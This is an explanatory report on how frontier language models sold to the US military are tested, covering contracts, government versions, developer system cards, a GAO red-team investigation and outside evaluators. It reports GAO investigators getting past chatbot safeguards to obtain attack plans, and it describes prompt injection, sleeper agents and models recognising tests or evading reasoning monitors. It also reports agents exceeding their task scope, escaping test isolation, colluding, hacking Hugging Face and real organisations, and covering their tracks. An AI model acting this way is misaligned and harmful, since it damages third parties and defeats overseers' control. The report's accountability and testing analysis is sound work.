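# Who tests frontier language models bought for US national-security use

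## The contracts, the models and the kinds of testing

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, draft reports and write computer code. Companies also use them to build agents, software that plans a task and carries it out in several steps. In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies offer it government versions, which are commercial models they have changed, configured or hosted for government customers. Several organizations test these models, each for its own purpose, and much of the testing is classified or unpublished.

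The developers test their own models before release. Outside testing firms measure models, or try to break them, for the developer or the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models before public release, under agreements that by May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, takes part in classified testing of what models can do in cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, tests models for knowledge that could help someone build one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the 2025 agreements and has committed to assessing the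 models' risks as it tries them out.

Two of these offices have changed names. The Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, and the center was called CAISSI by October 2026. The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, as The Vanguard USA reported, after President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's programs and partnerships did not change. Documents from 2025 and most of 2026 use the older names, CAISI and CDAO.

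### The 2025 awards

OpenAI's award came first, on 16 June 2025, according to the War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). Three more followed on 14 July on near-identical terms. The War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the recipients as Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. AIQ Phase can be identified as xAI by elimination, because the CDAO (2025) announced the same day that its four partners were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the contract notice does not connect the two companies.

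The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows" from all four companies. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explains that a generative model can suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also book the hotel with the traveller's credit card. OpenAI's announcement (2025) mentioned health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defense as intended uses. Anthropic's announcement promised working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the department's own material.

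Each award is a prototype other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding instrument for funding research and prototypes without all the rules that govern traditional contracts. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, points out that such agreements are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public record of its spending.

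The $200 million is the most that the Pentagon may spend under each agreement. At signing it obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company, about one percent of that maximum. The four awards add up to $800 million only if the CDAO exercises every option, and Breaking Defense noted that this was not guaranteed. A commercial copy of the procurement record for OpenAI, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2.0 million obligated in March 2026, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The copy for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, last modified in August 2025, gives the same sum and an end date of July 2027. These records may be out of date, because OpenAI and the Pentagon had expanded their agreement by March 2026. In principle, the Pentagon could respond to a bad test result by declining the next option and ending the spending.

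It is unclear whether anything in the paperwork ties spending to test results. The words "test and evaluation" appear in the award notices only in the name of the budget account that pays for the work. The CDAO did not mention testing in its July announcement. For its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked how the office had vetted the four models before the awards. A defense official replied that the department would assess their opportunities and risks "as part of" the prototyping, and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the reply a missed opportunity. He told DefenseScoop that to use a model operationally, the government needs both the companies' internal test results and the ability to run its own tests.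 He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training, because the government could examine a model far more thoroughly with them. Anthropic answered that it does not share its weights.

In September 2026, a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is the fullest public account of the four agreements' terms, though it dates them all to July 2025, which is a month late for OpenAI's. Under all four, the Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets, which are sets of standard tasks for scoring a model on military uses. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform, join them in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of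 coming models. These terms provide for an exchange of information, and none of the published passages requires a model to reach a particular score. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the risk forecasts in particular. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

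Of the contract passages made public, only OpenAI's include a heading for testing. One version of its expanded agreement, reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables. It defines Mission Models as models that are designed for national-security uses and have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording about refusals. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 keeps the testing heading, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it. The agreement therefore provides for some kind of testing, but who does it, what counts as a pass and what happens if a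 model fails remain unknown.

### The government versions

The four companies' products differ in how far they depart from the commercial originals and in where they run.

| Company | Government version | Launch | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov | June 2025 | Amazon Web Services | Classified; Claude also runs there inside Palantir's software |
| Google | Gemini for Government | August 2025 | Google's own cloud | Unclassified; agreement for classified networks, May 2026 |
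| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | Microsoft Azure and Azure Government | Unclassified |
| OpenAI | Custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | Early 2026 | Unclear | Unclassified |
| OpenAI | Models for classified use | Agreement of February 2026 | Cloud only; provider unclear | Classified |
| xAI | Grok for Government | July 2025 | Unclear | Agreements for classified networks, February and May 2026 |

The launch dates of ChatGPT Gov and Claude Gov come from R&D World, and the launch date of Grok for Government comes from Dawn. According to ExecutiveGov, the custom ChatGPT is for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models.

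Claude Gov and ChatGPT Gov have similar names but are quite different products. Anthropic says it custom-built the Claude Gov models for national-security customers, so the models themselves differ from those the public uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes ChatGPT Gov as a customized ChatGPT that runs in Microsoft's cloud and has administrative controls to help agencies meet federal cybersecurity rules. That description concerns hosting and controls more than the model's behavior, so test results for the commercial model may apply better to ChatGPT Gov than to Claude Gov. OpenAI has also offered custom national-security models "on a limited basis" since June 2025 but has not published how they differ from its other models.

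Claude Gov and Claude for Government are separate products, despite their similar names. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal offering Claude for Government to all three branches for one dollar (GSA, 2025). A test report on one product is not evidence about the other until someone has established what they share.

### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

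Anthropic reached the classified networks first. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it was also the first to provide custom models for national-security customers. Its rivals xAI and OpenAI followed with agreements in February 2026, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group.

The Pentagon's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven, which was correct that morning. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military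 use, is not on the list.

The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. An Impact Level (IL) is the Pentagon's grade for the sensitivity of the data that a cloud service may hold. IL5, the level of GenAI.mil, is for controlled but unclassified information, IL6 goes up to Secret, and IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. A company that has signed an agreement still needs permission to run on such a network. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still finalizing details, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorization yet (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

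The Pentagon does not mention testing in the release. It measures success by usage, reporting that 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense on 6 July that the department had given virtually no details of the contracts. She asked for their full text and for an account of the internal testing the department uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, a start-up. Reflection had not publicly released any AI model when the Pentagon chose it, so outsiders had none to examine.

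### Five kinds of test

"Testing" in this field covers at least five activities, and success in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how much it can help with a cyberattack. Testers often use a reduced-safeguard model, a copy with its refusals or filters weakened or removed, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

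A safeguard test checks whether someone who wants dangerous help can get it despite the model's safeguards. These are the refusals trained into the model, the filters around it and the monitoring of its users. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. How capable a model is doesn't determine how well it is guarded, so testers need to test both its capabilities and its safeguards.

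A security test checks whether an intruder can break into the software or its host, steal data or tamper with the model. Language models add their own weaknesses. Khlaaf warned in DefenseScoop that outsiders who only observe a model's outputs might recover sensitive military data it was trained on. She also described attackers who plant "sleeper agents", hidden behaviors that appear only when triggered.

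An operational test checks whether a system works for its intended users, on their tasks and under realistic conditions. Shanahan expected staff to use the models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, with serious consequences when a model invents something. A benchmark can measure how often a model invents a source, but not how often a tired analyst accepts the invention, which depends on the analyst's training and habits as much as on the model. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines.

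Monitoring in use starts after deployment. It is meant to detect errors or misuse that no earlier test revealed, and any changes an update has made to the system's behavior. It requires access to records of real use, which few people have on a classified network.

In a security authorization, an official formally accepts the risk of running a system on a government network. This is a decision rather than a test, so it belongs in none of these categories. Security tests normally inform the decision, but the official may accept known weaknesses or reject a system that tested well. Authorization at IL6 allows a service to hold Secret data, but it is not evidence that the model's answers are accurate.

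### From the laboratory to the mission

A hypothetical model, Larch, illustrates how test results can become outdated before a model reaches a military user. In the developer's laboratory, testers give a copy with reduced safeguards 100 practice hacking tasks, and it completes 30. They then send the normal version 100 dangerous requests, and it refuses 97.

The company next makes a government version of Larch. Intelligence analysts have legitimate reasons to ask about malware and explosives, so the company trains Larch to refuse less, and trains it further on defense documents. The figure of 97 no longer applies, because the change was meant to lower it. The 30 is doubtful too, because the extra training may have made Larch better or worse at hacking. Someone with access to the new version needs to repeat both tests on it.

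Then the company installs this version on a government cloud host's machines. If the weights stay the same, the capability results carry over fairly well. In the laboratory, however, a separate filter screened every request before it reached Larch, and that filter may be missing at the new host or run with different settings, so any safeguard result that depended on it no longer applies. The host's machines, accounts and connections also need their own security tests, because tests of the company's servers do not cover them.

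On the classified network, the developer may lose sight of Larch. Anthropic's head of public sector stated in a sworn declaration, reported by AIChief, that the company loses all access to Claude once it is on a contractor-run government system that is air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. He said Anthropic cannot update the model there or switch it off. He made the declaration in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, where lack of control helped the company's case, though the technical point is plausible for any isolated network. For Larch, it means that the developer's monitoring ends and someone with access to the network has to take over. The classified version also falls behind the public one. When the developer fixes a weakness in the public version, classified users keep the weakness until someone installs the fix, and new evaluations of the public version describe a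 model they do not have. OpenAI has sought to keep its staff involved in classified use. Under its published terms, it will have security-cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

The last step is the mission application. A contractor connects Larch to an intelligence database and a mapping tool, writes its standing instructions and lets it send queries by itself, much as Palantir has built Claude into military workflows. Larch can do things with these tools that the bare model could not, so the laboratory's capability evaluation may now understate its abilities. The database also creates a new security problem, because an adversary can plant text in a document that Larch will later read and treat as an instruction. A full operational test is possible only at this stage, when Larch has real users and tasks. The result applies only to this combination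 of model, tools and instructions, so the test has to start again when the contractor switches to a newer release of Larch.

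## What the developers test themselves

The developer tests a model first and has the most access to it. Its staff hold the weights, can make copies without safeguards and can try versions that nobody outside the company has seen. But the company earns money from the release, and it decides what counts as a pass.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI follow roughly the same steps. Each has published a safety framework, in which it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities or behavior and explains what it will do when a model crosses one. Its own teams then run capability evaluations and safeguard tests. Executives decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions, and the company reports the tests in a system card, also called a model card.

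### From thresholds to a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company based this judgment on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place that model below CB-2. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 as well.

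Anthropic also checks whether a model could speed up the development of further models. It concluded that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's research staff and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, studied the same question but did not set out to verify any claim about Anthropic's thresholds. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop "novel offensive capabilities".

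In one capability evaluation, Anthropic had a "helpful-only" variant, a reduced-safeguard model with less safety training, plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than the previous Opus model and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

In the safeguard tests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, two subjects close to the work of an intelligence agency. Anthropic also counts refusals of harmless requests, which were rare.

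Anthropic then tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards it applies in its commercial products. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A general readiness to help could explain both results. The commercial products have additional filters to catch some malicious requests, so a customer who receives the model without those filters depends much more on the model's own refusals.

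In a separate automated audit, Anthropic runs its models through thousands of simulated scenarios to see how they behave when they have some freedom to act. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best scores to date and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. The company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and acknowledges that the audit still has limits. The scenarios resemble an agent's work on a military network more than a list of dangerous questions does, but Anthropic chose them and did not design them around a military customer's tools.

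Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with restrictions. It gave the model the expanded biological safeguards it had built for Claude Fable, another of its model lines. For now, it has also set its cyber filters to block more than necessary, as a margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the service reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, and biologists whose research the filters obstruct can apply to a similar program.

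Developers can change the thresholds they set for themselves. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new system cards, objected to a change in Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The test used to be whether a model could significantly help an attacker, but is now whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which is harder for a model to do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic calls this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. The new wording matters for Opus 5.5 because Anthropic places that model below CB-2 on the grounds that it cannot replace experts.

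In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi also complains that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are "fully saturated", meaning that models now score so high that the tests no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic then has to rely on judgment, which outsiders cannot easily check against a score.

### How the other three compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. An internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It released the model the same month but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported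 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's system cards have tended to be shorter than Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reviews the card for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI tested whether the model would produce forbidden content, resist jailbreaks, avoid deleting a user's data by mistake and ask for confirmation before important actions. The model asked for confirmation in 94 percent of general cases and almost always before financial transactions. OpenAI also ran it on requests resembling ordinary user traffic, where it gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor but less often presented partial work as complete, and both results would matter to an intelligence analyst. Mowshowitz found the card "pretty thin" and doubted that its tests would reveal a new dangerous capability. This is one reviewer's opinion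 of an earlier model and may not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. It defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google has published model cards for its Gemini models, with separate reports on the framework for some of the most capable.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Two of its main criteria measure how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. The model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons, and it should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. A developer can meet the first criterion by adding a filter, even if the model behind it is highly dangerous. The score therefore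 tells a government buyer little if the buyer's version has a different filter or none.

### What the companies say about the government versions

Anthropic has been the most specific about how its government models behave. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and understand defense and intelligence documents better. It also said that they had undergone the same safety testing as its other Claude models. The announcement contained no scores, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card for Claude Gov. A model trained to refuse less should get different results on tests of refusal, so Anthropic can only mean that the testing procedure was the same.

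The relevant system card is easier to find for Claude for Government, the separate product for civilian and other agencies. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that the product now included Claude Fable 5.1, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Fable 5.1 is also sold to the public and has a system card. Carlson added that Mythos and Opus models would become available "on the high side", which usually means on classified networks. The Pentagon may not be among the customers, because it can remove Anthropic's products from its systems under an appeals court ruling that upheld one of the government's two actions against the company, as Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

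OpenAI announced its custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026. Its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the product as "safety-forward AI". According to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*, OpenAI also said that the data would stay inside the government environment and that the models would have safeguards "to support all lawful uses". It is unclear from this wording whether the safeguards are stricter or looser than the commercial ones. A filter that blocks questions about explosives, for example, prevents some unlawful uses but also obstructs the lawful work of a bomb-disposal team.

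The Pentagon launched the product, now called ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August. Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government sales, told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that it combined powerful tools with "clear safeguards", but he did not say what they were. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* list the product's features and its approval for IL5 data. Neither mentions a test of the model or names the OpenAI model the product runs on, so a reader cannot tell which system card might apply.

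Grok for Government appeared on the portal the same day. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI had said in July 2025 it would build custom models for national-security customers and offer them in classified environments. The version on GenAI.mil may be simpler. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, describes reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks", all of which a company can add without changing the model. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls both new products "custom variants" but does not describe any change to their refusals.

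Google's Gemini for Government has been on GenAI.mil since the portal opened in December 2025. TechRadar describes it as a "secured" version of Gemini, which suggests a difference in hosting more than in behavior. TechRadar also reports that Google and OpenAI allow the Pentagon to use their models for "any lawful government purpose". Google could grant the Pentagon that permission without retraining Gemini, so Gemini might still refuse requests that the contract allows. No test results for the government versions of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok appear to be public.

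### How far the results carry over

A government version of a commercial model may need some separate tests, even if the underlying model is the same. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of a single model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both contain the same knowledge of those subjects, so an evaluation of the underlying model applies to both. A test of Fable's safeguards, however, gives no assurance about Mythos.

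OpenAI makes a similar assumption about GPT-5.5-Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power for each answer. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tests it separately only where it expects the difference to matter. This is usually reasonable, but a model given more computing power may solve tasks that it failed in the original evaluation, even though its weights have not changed.

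Some published capability results may describe a government version better than the commercial one. A commercial customer who gives Opus 5.5 a cybersecurity task will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8. If a government version came without this rerouting, its users would get the full cyber capabilities that Anthropic measured. Similarly, the helpful-only variant's results in the influence campaign are a rough guide to what a customer could do with a version that rarely refuses.

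The argument is much weaker when a company has trained the model further, because the model's abilities may have changed too. Rerunning the original evaluations takes far less work than designing new ones. Anthropic probably did this for Claude Gov, if its statement about "the same" testing is accurate, but outsiders cannot see the results.

| Government product | Known relation to a commercial model | Do capability results carry over? | Do safeguard results carry over? |
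|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government with Fable 5.1 | Same named model | Probably | Only if the same filters run on the government service |
| Claude Gov | Custom models that refuse less | Uncertain | No |
| ChatGPT Mil | Custom product; underlying model not stated | Probably, if the weights are unchanged and someone can identify the model | Unknown |
| Gemini for Government | Secured version of Gemini | Probably, if the weights are unchanged | Unknown |
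| Grok for Government | Described only by its features | Probably, if the weights are unchanged | Unknown |

The importance of a missing safeguard result depends on who uses the product. Developers build most commercial safeguards against anonymous members of the public, but GenAI.mil's users are military and civilian staff whom the department can identify. The department may reasonably accept fewer refusals for them. But it also needs to know what happens when someone steals an account, or when an outsider hides instructions in a document the model reads. Fewer refusals could make both problems worse.

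### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). An agent exceeds its scope when, for example, its user asks it to test one server and it also breaks into the neighboring one.

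The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release, and the income from it, because of its own findings. Outside pressure may have contributed. Two months earlier, OpenAI had found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Another such scandal would have hurt OpenAI. The decision was also voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse it.

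The news concerned the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that cancels a public release can still offer the model to selected customers, such as the military. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it would also withhold the model from the government.

### The GAO investigation

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, secretly tested four products that their developers had already tested. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. The GAO published the results on 18 November.

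The GAO chose four widely used American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, based on survey and web-traffic data. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators posed as users who wanted to plan the attack and tried to get past any refusals. The developers did not know about the tests. The GAO has not released the prompts or revealed which platform gave which answers.

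All four platforms resisted at first but supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO investigators combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans, then checked them through research, surveillance and consulting experts. They judged the plans "largely viable". Some answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO did not test every instruction or claim that a real attack would succeed.

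The safeguards worked much of the time. Kevin Walsh of the GAO described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of the agency's prompts, in which the company's representatives said the model had given harmless answers to a third, refused a third and redirected the user toward something safer in the remaining third. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Walsh's reply that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that investigators still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

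A model with a high refusal rate can still fail such a test, partly because a tester can make many attempts. Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section, refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests. If every attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a user learns from each refusal, which raises the odds, and a company that notices the pattern can close the account, which lowers them. In the GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not establish whether these were safety measures or errors.

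The companies raised several objections. Anthropic questioned whether the platforms had given investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. The objection is serious because withholding easily available information prevents little harm. Anthropic also argued that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. The GAO accepted these points. Investigators tested each platform with only one scenario, so the results show that a determined user could get past the safeguards, but not how often one would succeed.

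OpenAI complained that the GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. The company also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. The GAO's report includes no outside verification of this result. Rerunning old requests is also an easier test than facing a new attacker, because an investigator who met a refusal would have changed the next request.

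Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, now responsible for Grok, wrote that it had improved "every layer of our technology stack" since the tests, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The only evidence so far that the newer models would do better comes from the companies.

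Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all in the consumer form available that spring. "Claude 4" and "the GPT-5 series" are too broad to identify an exact release, so readers cannot compare the GAO's findings line by line with a particular system card. The GAO did not test the government versions, whose safeguards could be stronger or weaker than the ones that failed in the spring. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government reached GenAI.mil only months later.

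## Outside testing firms and who hires them

The GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users, so they did not need the developers' help. Other outside testers usually need it, because they want to examine a model before its release or a version with reduced safeguards. Commercial firms and nonprofits test models under three arrangements, which differ in who pays and who receives the findings.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Who can limit or end the work |
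|---|---|---|---|
| A developer brings in a tester | The developer, or the tester's own donors | The developer, and the public if either side publishes | The developer |
| The Pentagon hires a tester | The Pentagon | The office that ordered the work | The Pentagon |
| A firm works with CAISI under a research agreement | The firm covers its own costs | CAISI and the firm | Usually either partner |

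Some firms work under more than one arrangement. Scale AI, a San Francisco company known for labeling training data, tests models for developers, has worked on tests for the Pentagon, and has an agreement with CAISI.

### Testers who work with the developer

A tester with the same access as a paying customer sees only the model's answers. Testers learn more from a version with reduced safeguards, and more still if they can read the model's written reasoning or examine its weights. The developer decides which of these kinds of access to offer.

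Irregular, a security company that has tested earlier models for OpenAI, compared the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100 percent success in simulated attacks on networks, compared with 94 percent for Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 85 percent. In evasion, Astra averaged 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

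Two of these tests are now saturated. The results give no reason to think OpenAI played down the danger, because its rating of Critical is at least as severe as Irregular's judgment.

Other outside testers examined how Astra behaves as an agent. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* by the analyst firm Futurum. Futurum did not find the outside results reassuring overall. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that developers invite to test their models, found that Astra sometimes acted outside the scope of its task even when the instructions made that scope explicit.

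The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with a supplier's software to reach its customers. OpenAI's cyber filters were off during these tests, so the figures are more relevant to a government version with fewer filters than to the public product.

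Outside testers do not always get to examine the version that the developer releases, and a late change can make their work out of date before the launch. Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to run the tests it needed to verify this, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

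Many findings from outside testers reach the public through the developer's system card, which the developer can revise. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The update clarified which alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as intended) OpenAI had constructed after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. These changes made the card more candid, but customers were already using the model.

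The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the companies can nevertheless limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. A firm that depends on developers for access, and often for income, has a reason to avoid quarrels with them. It also cannot stop a release. It can only publish its findings, if its agreement with the developer allows that.

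Outside testers also face the problem that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it would in real use, and better access may only partly solve this. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra appeared to recognize tests more often than GPT-6 Astra did, a tendency called evaluation awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz also notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model can keep its recognition of a test out of its written reasoning, a tester who reads that reasoning may not notice it.

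### Tests that reached real systems

To measure a model's hacking skills, testers have to give it something to attack. They normally build a practice network and isolate it so that the model cannot reach anyone else's computers. In 2026 this isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure test, hacked into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The evaluation group METR later investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring program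 worked.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches some time before announcing them, but the delay suggests that nobody was watching closely enough to stop the models as they left the test.

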